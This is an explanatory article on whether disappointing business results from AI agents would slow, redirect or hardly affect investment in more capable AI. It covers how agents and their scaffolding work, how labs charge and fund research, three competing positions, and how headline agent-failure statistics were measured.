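# Whether commercial failure of AI agents slows or redirects investment in more capable AI

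## How a company's experience with agents could reach the training of new models

An AI agent is a computer system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. Companies buy agents to answer customers, write software and do other office work. Many of these agents run on models from a few companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and customers' payments help fund the training of the next models. If agents disappoint the companies that buy them, that could affect the model developers' research. People who follow the industry disagree about whether it would slow the development of more capable models, redirect it or have little effect on it.

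### What an agent does in a company

A furniture shop might use an agent to handle complaints. A customer writes that a table arrived with a cracked leg and requests a refund. The agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open the shop's order records or move money itself. Instead, it writes a request in a fixed format to look up the order, and ordinary software runs the lookup and returns the result as text. The model gets the refund policy the same way, then writes to the customer for a photograph. Once the photograph arrives, the model writes a request to refund the card. The software pays refunds below a set amount immediately and holds larger ones until an employee approves them.

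This cycle of calling the model, acting and feeding back the result is the simplest form of agent that Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) describe in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* contrasts agents, which adapt each step to the result of the last, with conventional automated workflows, which follow a path that a programmer set beforehand. Published definitions also stress independence. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both refer to systems that pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". The shop's agent has less freedom than that, because an employee is involved in the larger refunds, so "limited human direction" is the safer description of agents in companies.

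The software around the model is its scaffolding. Gertler and colleagues prefer the word "harness" and divide it into eight parts, most of which are visible in the shop. Planning software breaks up the task and decides when to stop. Memory stores the photograph and the order number. Tools connect the model to the order records and the payment system, and standing instructions tell it how the shop treats its customers. A sandbox limits which machines and files the agent can touch, and permissions determine what it may do there without asking. Checks and logs let the shop find out what went wrong, and the last part handles retries and time limits. Some engineers distinguish the two words. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for putting the agent together before the first prompt and "harness" for what runs it afterwards. The distinction is hard to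 maintain in practice because the running software keeps rebuilding what the builders prepared.

An agent's performance can depend heavily on its scaffolding, the software built around the model. Gertler and colleagues cite a coding test, SWE-Bench Mobile, on which the same model solved 2% of 50 tasks inside one product's software and 12% inside another's. The comparison did not equalize the computing power each product used, so the software may not account for the whole gap. Still, a shop whose agent refunds the wrong people cannot tell from the mistake alone whether it needs a better model or tighter permissions, and only a better model requires research from the laboratory.

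### How the laboratory charges

Laboratories measure and sell use of their models in tokens, units of text of about three quarters of an English word. A business that builds its own agent usually pays by the token, at one price for the text the model reads and another for the text it writes. Agents use many tokens because the scaffolding typically sends the model the record of the task so far at each step, so a task with twice the steps can require the model to read well over twice as much text. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Rolfes describes the growth as customers running more agents, the agents completing more steps, and each task using more tokens.

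The other common arrangement is a subscription, with a flat fee per user up to a usage limit. The laboratory bears the cost of heavy users and profits from light ones. According to 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, AI companies are also trying success-based pricing, where the customer pays when the work is done correctly.

The form of contract affects how quickly a laboratory learns that its agents are failing. Under success-based pricing, the laboratory loses its fee the day a task fails. Under token pricing, it earns as much from a failed task as from a successful one, and more if the agent repeats steps before giving up.

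### What counts as failure

Companies use the word "failure" for different kinds of events. Many projects never get beyond a pilot, which is a trial with a few users or a narrow set of cases. The consultancy Deloitte describes "pilot fatigue" in firms that stay at this stage. A company that abandons a pilot stops paying a small bill, and the AI laboratory mainly loses a sale it hoped for.

A deployment is an agent at work in the company's real operations, where customers, money or production code depend on it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of people who build agents, uses a broader definition that counts both pilots and production systems as "deployed agents", so its findings about deployment also cover trials. Commercial failure, in the strict sense, means that a company cancels a deployment, rolls it back, or keeps it without a measurable return. In the shop, a rollback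 would mean that employees handle the complaints again. An agent without a measurable return would go on answering complaints while the shop employed as many people as before, some of them now checking its work. A rollback ends revenue that the laboratory was already receiving, whereas a company that keeps an agent without a measurable return goes on paying for it, at least until someone reviews the budget.

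Spending can also stop growing when customers are satisfied. The shop likes its agent but has no second job for one. This may hurt a laboratory that has planned on growth more than a handful of cancellations would. Anthropic describes its dependence on growth in its stock-market prospectus, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

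### Where the money comes from and where it goes

A laboratory gets money from customers, investors and lenders. It can sell shares to private investors or to the public, but only newly issued shares bring it cash. Anthropic notes in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it will receive nothing from the shares that existing holders sell in its public offering.

The cloud companies are harder to classify. The largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centers. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that all three rent computing power to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. Suppliers such as the chip company Broadcom may also finance Anthropic's purchases, in which case some of the money would return to the firms that provided it.

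On the other side of the accounts, computing power, or compute, is the largest item. Serving compute answers customers' requests. Research compute goes into developing new models: experiments, most of which never become a product, and the long training runs, which occupy tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Many chips can do either job. Researchers' pay and the purchase of data belong with research compute, and together they make up capability investment, the money that goes into making models more capable. Sales staff, offices and the like are other costs. All this fits in one line:

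capability investment = revenue − cost of serving customers − other costs + new outside finance

The line is an accounting identity, so it holds regardless of what causes what, as long as "outside finance" includes any cash the laboratory draws from earlier fundraising. A hypothetical laboratory illustrates it, with figures in billions of dollars a year.

| | Before | Customers cut spending by a quarter | Investors also halve their support |
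|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Cost of serving customers | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Other costs | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| New outside finance | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Capability investment | 20 | 17 | 11 |

Losing 5 in revenue reduces capability investment by only 3, because serving fewer customers costs less. The nervous investors reduce it by twice as much as the departing customers do. If investors had put in 15 instead of 12, research would have lost no funding.

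Contracts for compute make it harder for a laboratory to adjust when customers leave. Suppose the laboratory had planned to spend 14 billion on research compute and 6 on researchers and data, and had signed in advance for all its compute, 8 for serving customers and 14 for research. After the customers leave, it has 27 coming in but still owes 22 for compute and 4 for other costs, which leaves 1 for researchers and data instead of 6. It can use the chips that no longer serve customers for research, so research still gets 17 in total, but 16 of that is compute, a split no laboratory would choose. The obvious solution is to raise more money. In the last column, the laboratory owes 26 and receives 21, so it must cover the difference from its reserves, renegotiate, or default.

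The example assumes that each customer pays more than the company spends to serve them. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, a consultancy's advice to business buyers, describes AI usage as still partly subsidized. If a customer pays less than the company spends to serve them, losing that customer leaves more money for research that year, though it may still frighten investors.

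### The chain, link by link

A failed agent can hold back a future model only if the customer spends less as a result and this reduces the laboratory's revenue. Outside finance then has to fail to make up the difference, or shrink because revenue fell. The laboratory also has to respond by buying or using less compute for research, and the lost compute has to matter for capability. Each step is plausible, but any of them might not happen.

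An agent's results can guide a customer's budget only if the customer can measure them. *AlphaEval* (2026), a set of tests drawn from companies' real tasks, starts from the observation that building an agent is easier than finding out whether it works. A company that cannot measure the return may keep paying in the hope that the agent works, or cancel a useful one. A company that does see a failure may spend more, either by adding checks that consume tokens or by moving to a more expensive model. It may also drop one kind of agent, such as one that handles complaints, and spend the same budget on a coding agent.

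Lower spending by the customer may also not reach the laboratory, or not soon. The shop may well have bought its agent from a software firm that rents the underlying model. If the shop pays that firm a fixed fee, a change in how much it uses the agent affects the firm's margin first. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been moving business customers from contracts they can leave at little or no notice towards multi-year deals that offer cheaper tokens in exchange for a fixed minimum spend. Under such a deal, the customer owes the minimum until the term ends, even if it stops using the agent. A customer who switches laboratories doesn't change the laboratories' combined revenue, though the switch may change which of them can afford the next training run.

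How revenue affects outside funding depends on what investors think they are buying. The essay *finance and ai timelines*, on the forum LessWrong, interprets AI companies' valuations as bets that they will become technology giants with ordinary profits. On that view, weak sales make investors reluctant and lead them to press the laboratory to move people and compute from research to products that sell. Investors who are paying for a chance at far more powerful AI would care less about this year's complaints about agents. Commenters on the essay added that frontier work could continue inside profitable technology companies, or with state money, if private investors withdrew. That could sustain the field as a whole but would do little for a laboratory without such backing. Cloud partners have reason to support a laboratory that buys their services, but also to keep scarce chips for their own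 models.

Compute commitments, which are contracts to buy computing power in future years, can for a few years keep a laboratory's compute from falling with its revenue. Kahn writes that Anthropic must pay for much of the computing power it has signed for, however little its customers use. A laboratory in that position cannot quickly cut compute when sales drop, so its research may continue unaffected. Reserves can also protect research, and Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company still holds most of the money it has raised. This protection lasts only as long as the reserves and the lenders' patience do. A laboratory that exhausts both may have to cut compute all at once, whereas one with looser contracts would have cut it year by year.

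The last step is from compute to capability. Compute is only one input, and algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same capability with less compute, can make up for some of a shortfall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes recent gains that came from training models to reason in explicit steps and giving them longer to do it, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger training runs. This reasoning uses more compute both in training and each time a customer asks a question, so developers still have to pay for compute. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, takes relatively little compute, but the stronger model must already exist, so distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier.

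In an exchange under an essay by the writer Benjamin Todd on a possible crash in AI stocks, a reader argued that AI is unusually exposed to a loss of funding, because growth in compute and better algorithms both depend on growing investment and on people joining the field. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in compute spending would slow progress a lot, but replied that past investment had already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute. He said a cut today might take a couple of years to have an effect, and advances in the meantime might bring investors back. The reader conceded the point and came to see a downward spiral, in which less investment leads to weaker models and weaker models attract less investment, as less likely. Better models can also fix the complaints agent, if they arrive before funding runs short.

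## Three answers: failure slows the frontier, redirects it, or hardly touches it

People who argue about these links mostly take one of three positions. The slowdown position is that disappointed customers will lead to less money for AI research, and progress will slow. The redirection position is that the money will stay but go into making agents work. The insulation position is that the companies paying for the largest models have reasons to build them that this year's customers cannot change. Few people hold one position and reject the others outright. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, published arguments that fit slowdown in some months of 2026 and arguments that fit insulation in others.

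### Slowdown

The reader who argued with Todd about a crash in AI stocks compared AI with the iPhone. Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it, so a fall in investment would probably have done the phone's technology little harm. AI laboratories are in the opposite position, because each step forward has cost them far more than the last. The argument below is the reader's, with one step added from Todd and one from Slok.

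1. Growth in compute and algorithmic progress, which together drive AI forward, depend on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field.
2. Investors supply the money because they expect revenue to grow very fast, so revenue that merely grows too slowly can be enough to make them sell.
3. Companies buy AI in large quantities only while it is cheap, because they have not yet turned it into higher sales, profits or savings on any large scale.
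4. Once investors see this, investment stops growing and fewer people join the field. Compute and algorithms then advance more slowly, and AI with them.

Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, estimated that to justify spending on AI chips at the time, AI software would need to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year within a couple of years, and close to a trillion by 2030. A single year in which revenue failed to double might set off a sell-off. That could happen even while the models kept improving, if companies were slow to use them. Startups without revenue would then struggle to raise money, and some would fail.

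Todd expected only a "modest lengthening" of timelines and thought the market was still underpricing AI's long-term effects. He thought share prices could crash without investment falling much, because the hyperscalers earn steady money from other businesses. That reasoning has since weakened. He later told the reader that the hyperscalers' capital expenditure is now much higher relative to their revenue, and that more of the spending on compute relies on debt.

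Silicon Valley assumes that demand for compute is unlimited, Slok wrote in Apollo's *Slowing Token Spend Shows Compute Demand Isn't Unlimited*, but the demand "may exist only when compute is effectively free". *AI交易裂缝扩大* (roughly, "Cracks widen in the AI trade"), an October 2026 Chinese report by 许, gives his fuller argument that whether the data-center boom can last depends on the price users will pay, not on floor space or electricity. Users will keep paying, he argues, only if the tokens they buy bring in revenue or cut costs. He does not see such gains at scale yet and leaves open whether they will come. In his view, companies tolerate an agent without a measurable return only while the bill is small.

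Weak sales would slow investment only if they affected the people who finance data centers. In *A Slower AI Payoff Would Be Everyone's Problem*, Apollo's economist Slok (2026) argues that if the hyperscalers' profits took longer to arrive than analysts expect, share prices built on a fast payoff would fall, and the fall would spread to chipmakers and power suppliers. The hyperscalers would have to borrow more to keep building, which could lower their credit ratings. In Apollo's *AI Boom*, he argues that the US central bank's interest-rate rises since 2022 reduced office building but not data-center building because rising shares in seven large technology companies were ultimately financing the data centers. If that is right, a fall in those shares could reduce data-center building even though higher interest rates did not.

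A slowdown could also happen without agents failing. *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning* (Shontell, 2026) reports that Chris Wood, a strategist at the bank Jefferies, expects "massive capital destruction" in the United States. Wood thinks cheap Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, will turn language models into a commodity. A shop could then be satisfied with its complaints agent while paying an American laboratory nothing for it.

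Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, described a third route in June 2024, in remarks collected in strangecosmos's *Is the AI industry in a bubble?* Covello doubted that AI would ever justify its cost, but thought the large technology companies had "no choice" except to keep spending while their profits held up. If profits fell, AI experiments would be among the first things they cut. If so, a wave of failed agents could have no effect on AI investment in a good year but end it in a bad one. Covello also guessed that investors' enthusiasm might fade within 12 to 18 months if no important uses appeared. That period ended in December 2025, and the hyperscalers have raised their spending a great deal since.

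If the slowdown case is right, laboratory revenue should flatten and AI shares should fall first. Lenders should then become stricter, starting with startups and small data-center firms. Chip orders should drop next, and some time later the largest training runs should stop growing. *The coming crash* (2025), a column in the Cyprus Mail, describes a pessimistic version in which the hardware survives to serve another AI boom in the 2030s, one that "could be seriously delayed".

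### Redirection

On the redirection view, a cancelled agent is mainly information for the laboratory about what to build next.

1. When a company drops an agent or limits its use, there is usually a specific reason. The agent makes too many mistakes, does not learn from them, cannot reach the company's systems, or costs more than the job is worth.
2. A laboratory that fixes the problem gains customers. One that ignores it loses them to competitors whose models are nearly as good.
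3. Fixing it takes the same kinds of researchers and chips as other model development, plus better scaffolding.
4. Laboratories therefore respond to failure by changing what they work on, while their total spending stays roughly where it was.

Several people argue for parts of this view, with different motives. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and then the laboratory Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters in November 2024 that gains had leveled off from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever," he said. He has since declared the age of scaling over and an age of research begun, according to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, an essay by a sceptic of the current boom. He complains that models generalize inadequately, meaning they do badly on cases unlike those they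 learned from, and he had earlier named reliability as a problem.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a milder account in January 2025. He wrote that the thing being scaled "changes a bit" every so often, and that the new focus in 2024 was reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, which taught models to reason in steps. This is a good example of a laboratory changing the direction of its research without reducing it. But it is weak evidence that unhappy customers caused the change, because in these remarks both Amodei and Sutskever give technical reasons and neither mentions companies that were dissatisfied with their agents.

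Businesses complain about the same missing abilities that sceptics list. Strangecosmos says that models do not go on learning after training, may need a thousand examples where a person needs one or two, and generalize poorly. In the furniture shop, an employee who corrects a refund on Monday may have to correct the same mistake on Tuesday, unless the scaffolding has stored the correction. Strangecosmos expects a crash partly because more scaling may never fix these flaws. The essay also argued in late 2025 that the main methods of scaling were close to exhaustion, but laboratories have since released much more capable models. A supporter of redirection would see the same flaws as problems for researchers to work on.

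Work on reliability can also make a model more capable, so this case differs from a slowdown. Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to finish a task, any mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. The chance of finishing correctly is then the chance of getting one step right, raised to the 50th power.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing 50 steps correctly |
|---|---|
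| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Real agents can notice and undo some of their mistakes, so the numbers are exaggerated. Still, improving reliability by one or two percentage points per step turns an agent that needs constant supervision into one that can work alone for much longer. A laboratory that improved reliability only to reduce customer complaints would therefore also build a more autonomous system.

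The effect of price is less clear. Ara Kharazian, chief economist at Ramp, which handles card payments for tens of thousands of American businesses, told Fortune (2026) that businesses are willing to pay high prices but compare them with what else is on sale. The mid-priced models, he said, "are also really good". *Tokenomics*, from the large trading firm Citadel Securities, also finds that cost pushes users towards cheaper models when they do not need the best one. FXStreet's *Apollo calls BS on tokenomics but the AI invoice still matters* (2026) reports that companies set spending caps and alerts, and use software that sends each task to the cheapest suitable model. Coding, research and other valuable work stays with the expensive models.

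According to Goldman Sachs figures reported by 许, total token use rose about 18-fold between December 2025 and late September 2026, but demand for the profitable frontier models grew only half as fast. A laboratory that follows its customers would therefore put effort into models that are cheap to run. Demand for tokens also appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve them, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI. More efficient serving would therefore let a laboratory sell more from the chips it has. It may also leave more chips free for research, though the laboratory could use them for something else.

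Redirected investment can also move away from the frontier. In *Bubble Politics*, the policy writer Anton Leicht points to August 2025, when OpenAI gave the long-awaited name GPT-5 to a release that mainly improved the product and the experience of using it. He took this as a sign of interest in making money from roughly current abilities before pushing the public frontier further. The LessWrong essay on finance and timelines predicts that investors will press for this when sales are weak. Moving money from a large training run to a better shopping assistant slows progress on the most capable models, even if total investment stays the same.

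If the redirection view is right, laboratories' budgets should hold steady through a period of customer complaints, while more of their research goes into long tasks, memory and checking. Prices should fall, and the next year's agents should fail less often at the jobs that companies had taken away from them.

### Insulation

On the third view, agents may disappoint and share prices may fall, but neither is likely to matter much to the people building the most capable models.

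1. The largest technology companies believe that building too little is a greater risk than building too much.
2. They can pay for it out of other businesses, and they have already committed much of the money for the next few years. They also face rivals, at home and in other countries, who would not stop if they did. If private money ran short, governments might replace it.
3. Compute is scarce, so other users, among them the laboratories' own researchers, will take whatever capacity a disappointed customer gives up.
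4. AI far beyond today's could arrive before ordinary companies have finished learning to use the AI they have.
5. Cancelled agents, or even a crash in share prices, will therefore cost AI research little time.

The belief about risk comes from the executives who decide the spending. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* quotes Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, as saying that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He argues that data centers have long lives and that Alphabet could use surplus ones for other things. Andy Jassy of Amazon wrote in April 2026 that AI was neither over-hyped nor in a bubble, at least for Amazon, and that it would earn a good return. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, told Shontell in October 2026 that the company would spend "significantly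 more" in 2027 than in 2026.

All three are defending their budgets to shareholders, so their confidence is weak evidence that the spending will pay off. It is better evidence that the spending will continue, because they decide it. The same executives are less sure about other companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in September 2026 that he was worried about "the world's" plans for compute but not his own company's. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described earlier building booms, in railroads and optical fiber, in which people borrowed too much and then faced a couple of years of weak demand. The infrastructure proved valuable, but many of the companies that built it went out of business.

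Rivalry makes it hard for any one AI company to stop investing. Amodei has said that he, like everyone else, risks overextending. He says competition between companies, and with "authoritarian adversaries", creates "a lot of pressure to push things". That pressure does not depend on whether customers, such as a furniture shop, keep their agents.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Bubble Bubble Toil and Trouble* (2025) makes the fullest argument that a crash would matter little. If a bubble means prices with no plausible future profits behind them, as in 2000, Mowshowitz sees none. If it means that the Nasdaq, an American share index heavy in technology companies, will fall by 20% and stay down for six months, he puts the chance at about 25% within a few years. Such a fall would not necessarily be evidence about the technology. A share price that includes a small chance of an enormous payoff has to drop if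 the payoff comes to look less likely or more distant, even if the business keeps growing. He thinks most such falls "would presumably slow down progress slightly", except those that happen because AI has slowed down or because laboratories turn out not to capture the profits.

One commenter on the LessWrong post asked how the effect could be so small, since labs need huge sums to build data centers and pay skilled people to produce training data. The commenter added that in a crisis, investors might hold back more than the economics justify, because each does what they think a responsible investor should do. Another commenter answered that the US government could sponsor the work directly, or the Chinese Communist Party could sponsor a Chinese project, but doubted that today's methods would produce superhuman researchers in any case.

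The objection is a good one. Mowshowitz may be right that a crash would be weak evidence about the technology, but a laboratory that must raise money every year can run out during a panic that later proves mistaken. Governments might step in, but that would change who builds the most capable models, which could affect how carefully they are built.

Leicht, whose example illustrated redirection, mainly supports the third answer, that failure hardly touches the frontier. He expected a market correction to lower the leading laboratories' valuations, limit their access to compute and lead a few researchers to leave. But he thought progress would continue, because most of the money for the next few years of building was already committed and many researchers are "missionaries not mercenaries". He even suggested that the compute needed for general AI might already be on order.

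In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is plainly smarter than the greatest human experts in 90% of fields. He gives a 50% chance that it takes less than four years and a 25% chance that it takes less than one. He expects companies to take longer than that to adopt the earlier kind, so in most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI comes first. This weakens the idea that laboratories must wait for the economy to catch up. But his interval begins only once AI can do most knowledge work, and agents that cannot yet be trusted with refunds are some distance short of that. Someone has to fund AI development until then.

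A laboratory's own use of its models might shorten those years. In the discussion under Todd's essay, Greg Colbourn, who is very worried about extinction, predicted that AI able to automate most work would be used to develop AI, with dangerous results soon after. A laboratory in that position gets more value from its models than any outside customer does, so it does not need to satisfy outside buyers. But it still needs chips, and outsiders currently pay for most of them.

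If the insulation view is right, the hyperscalers' building plans and the laboratories' release dates should survive a bad year for agents and a fall in AI shares. Early signs are mixed. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 13% after it published results on October 28, 2026 showing that it had spent more cash than it took in, according to *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026). Subhani still expected large technology companies to keep spending because none of them wants to fall behind on compute. Hoffman (2026) makes continued spending depend on shareholders in *Hyperscalers won't stop spending until shareholders make them*. The case for insulation may be strong for a company that can ignore its shareholders, but it weakens as more of the money comes from lenders.

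### How more than one can be right

The three answers conflict less than their supporters suggest, partly because they describe different periods. Compute contracts run for years, so a laboratory that loses customers has time to move researchers to the problems that made them leave. If the researchers fix those problems, revenue recovers before the contracts end and there is no slowdown. Otherwise, the slowdown begins only after two years in which commercial failure seemed to have little effect. A short slowdown and a redirection can also overlap. The hypothetical laboratory that lost a quarter of its revenue had little left to pay researchers, and its managers would probably have assigned those they kept to work that brought customers back quickly.

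The answers also apply to different companies. Alphabet can finance a bad year from advertising, unlike a startup with no revenue or a small data-center company that has borrowed to buy chips for a single large customer. A crash that removed the weaker firms might slow the field a little and increase Alphabet's share of it.

A commenter on the LessWrong question *How long do AI companies have to achieve significant capability gains* gives rough figures for a scenario in which AI companies survive but the frontier slows. OpenAI and Anthropic might each reach about $100 billion in annual revenue just from wider adoption of AI not much better than current models. Data centers that draw one gigawatt of electricity cost $10 billion to $15 billion a year to run. Each company could therefore afford about five gigawatts, at $50 billion to $75 billion a year, and technology giants such as Google and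 Meta could support the same scale from their own resources.

In this scenario every laboratory stays in business, but the frontier advances more slowly than the recent trend. If recent growth continued, each company would want a single five-gigawatt training system by 2028, whereas the five gigawatts in the commenter's scenario have to cover everything, including the chips that answer customers. The commenter adds that a slowdown would do more damage if it came later, after capability gains had drawn in more debt.

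Some of the remaining disagreement comes from how people measure progress. In *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, another forum discussion, a commenter estimates that a bursting bubble might leave the compute behind models in 2031 up to three times lower than an optimistic projection, which is 200 to 400 times the compute behind models now in use. A third of that would still be roughly 70 to 130 times today's level. This would look like a severe slowdown compared with the projection, but hardly like one compared with today.

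The three answers cannot all be true. Total spending on the most capable models falls sharply, holds steady while its purpose changes, or does neither.

### The questions on which they part

Most of the disagreement comes down to matters of fact, some of which people can check now.

1. Are agents failing in companies' real operations? Slowdown and redirection both assume that many are. Surveys that count abandoned pilots do not settle it.

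2. Do disappointed customers spend less in total? Spending is price multiplied by use, so it can grow while prices fall if use rises faster. Optimists often cite Jevons's paradox, the idea that a cheaper resource can end up costing its users more in total because they use so much more of it. Slok (2026), in *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills*, found exactly this in June, four months before he wrote that demand might exist only when compute is nearly free. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, a venture capitalist, used Ramp's data to show token use rising 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold, which means the average price per token fell by more than half. The same company's figures, as 许 reports them, show almost no growth in spending in August and September 2026. Both can hold if a long rise stopped in late summer.

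Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, sees the same flattening on OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many models. He describes the price elasticity of demand, or how much use rises as prices fall, as approaching zero. Flat spending alone would not show that, because if spending stays level while prices fall, use must be rising as fast as prices fall, an elasticity of about one. At zero, spending would fall along with the price, which would be far worse for the laboratories. In contrast, Citadel Securities' *Elastic Expectations* notes that the cost of renting AI chips recovered in 2026 while token prices kept falling, and takes this as tentative evidence that cheaper AI creates enough new use to keep the chips busy.

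3. How many buyers will pay for the best model when a cheaper one does the job? The technology analyst Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, treats this as the first thing to ask about the market's long-term shape, and thinks nobody can forecast the answer yet, because supply, demand, costs and buyers' returns are all unknown. If few buyers will pay, laboratories will find it hard to finance frontier models from sales, however well agents perform.

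4. What sets spending on compute? It might be the laboratories' revenue, the hyperscalers' other profits, or the patience of lenders. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, wrote in October 2025 that only general AI could justify the investments planned for the coming decade. If investors agree with him, even a good year for complaints agents should not reassure them. Lenders have begun to ask. Slok (2026), in *The Market Is Asking Questions*, reported in July that the cost of insuring some AI companies' debt against default had started to rise, and that the market wanted to know whether AI would earn back its cost before the chips and buildings lost their value. Yet in August Slok (2026), in *Why Higher Rates Are Slowing the Economy Less Than in Past Cycles*, pointed to expected returns and "strategic capacity needs" to explain why data-center construction had kept growing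 through years of higher interest rates.

5. What do laboratories do when their agents disappoint, and does it make their models more capable? Longer and more dependable work counts as progress towards general AI in a way that a cheaper chatbot does not.

6. How long would committed compute and leftover hardware carry research through a crash? Todd guessed a couple of years for the effect of a cut to appear. Earlier crashes in telecommunications and internet companies are the obvious comparison, though an optical fiber keeps its value for much longer than a chip does.

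7. Would a crash itself be evidence about the technology? Todd thought it might show that investors expected companies to adopt AI more slowly. The writer of *If an AI financial bubble popped*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, would change their view only slightly, and trusts direct information about what models can do and how far companies use them more than share prices. They add that the rule has to work in both directions. Anyone who would lengthen their timelines after a crash should have been shortening them throughout the boom.

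## Whether companies' agent deployments are failing

People who say that companies' agents are failing in practice usually cite one of four figures: 95% of organizations get no return from generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), 42% of companies abandon most of their AI projects, companies will cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, or 74% of large companies have pulled a customer-facing agent out of service. Only the last figure describes agents that were already in use, and it measures the share of companies that withdrew an agent, not the share of agents withdrawn.

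### Where the failure figures come from

Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, based the 95% figure on six months of research for Project NANDA, an MIT group that works on ways for agents to cooperate. They reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and collected questionnaires from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. Fortune (2025) reported a larger sample for the same study, with 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees.

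The summary of the study states that 95% of organizations get "zero return". The shares behind that statement look less dramatic.

| Share of organizations that | General-purpose chatbots | Task-specific AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| put them to successful use | 40% | 5% |

The 95% includes the 40% of organizations that never investigated a task-specific tool and another 40% that investigated one but did not pilot it. Among organizations that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded, compared with four in five of those that piloted a chatbot such as ChatGPT. For a pilot to count as a success, users or executives had to credit the tool with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so small monthly savings would not qualify.

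The NANDA study calls its numbers "directionally accurate" and warns that organizations may define success differently. It also applies the 5% figure to pilots in one place and to enterprises in another. The study supports the modest claim that in early 2025 few companies had a specialized AI tool that their own people credited with a large gain. It is poor evidence about agents, because most of the tools that disappointed could not remember earlier work or learn from corrections. The study recommends agents with memory as the remedy, linked by systems that include NANDA's own.

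S&P Global (2025), a financial information company, surveyed 1,006 mid-level and senior professionals in North America and Europe. It found that the share of companies that abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production rose from 17% to 42% in a year. These figures cover AI projects in general, not just agents, and only projects abandoned before deployment.

Counting the companies that scrapped most of their projects also exaggerates the change. Suppose every company ran five projects, each with the same chance of being scrapped. If that chance were 30%, about 16% of companies would lose at least three projects. If it were 46%, the average share of projects that respondents said their organizations scrapped, about 42% would. In this example, the project failure rate rises by about half, but the share of companies losing most of their projects becomes about two and a half times as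 large.

Most of the same respondents thought AI had helped. Some 76% saw a positive effect on revenue growth, down from 81% a year earlier, and 74% saw a positive effect on costs, down from 79%. But 46% of those whose organizations had invested in generative AI could not name any objective on which it had a strong positive effect. The respondents sound disappointed, but few seem to think the money was wasted.

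Gartner (2025), a firm that advises companies on technology, forecast in June 2025 that over 40% of agent projects will be cancelled by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and weak risk controls. Its announcement does not explain how it reached that number. The announcement mentions a poll of 3,412 people at a webinar, but the poll asked how much their organizations had invested in agents, not what they had cancelled. Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents had a real one, because many had relabelled chatbots and older automation software. A company that cancels a relabelled chatbot learns little about agents. The same announcement predicts that agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, compared with none in 2024, so Gartner expected the use of agents to grow despite the cancellations.

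A later survey by Gartner (2025) comes closer to measuring whether deployments are failing. In October 2025, 45% of marketing-technology leaders with agents in pilots or production said the agents they had bought did not deliver the business performance the sellers had promised.

The 74% comes from Sinch, which sells software for messaging and calling customers. According to Sinch's *About "The AI Production Paradox" research* (2026), an outside panel recruited 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries in January 2026. All worked at companies with at least 1,000 employees and were responsible for how their company used AI to communicate with customers. According to Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), the survey asked whether the company had "ever" rolled back or shut down a deployed agent because of a "governance failure". The 74% is a share of the companies that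 had put an agent into production, which were 62% of those surveyed. A company that briefly shut down an agent and then resumed using it would count the same as one that abandoned its agent.

Companies that described their safeguards as fully mature had an even higher rollback rate, 81%. Sinch says this is because good monitoring reveals failures that other companies miss. Another possible reason is that experienced companies run more agents. If a company runs 13 agents and each has a 10% chance of being rolled back, the chance of at least one rollback is about 75%. A rate like Sinch's could therefore arise even if 90% of agents were never rolled back.

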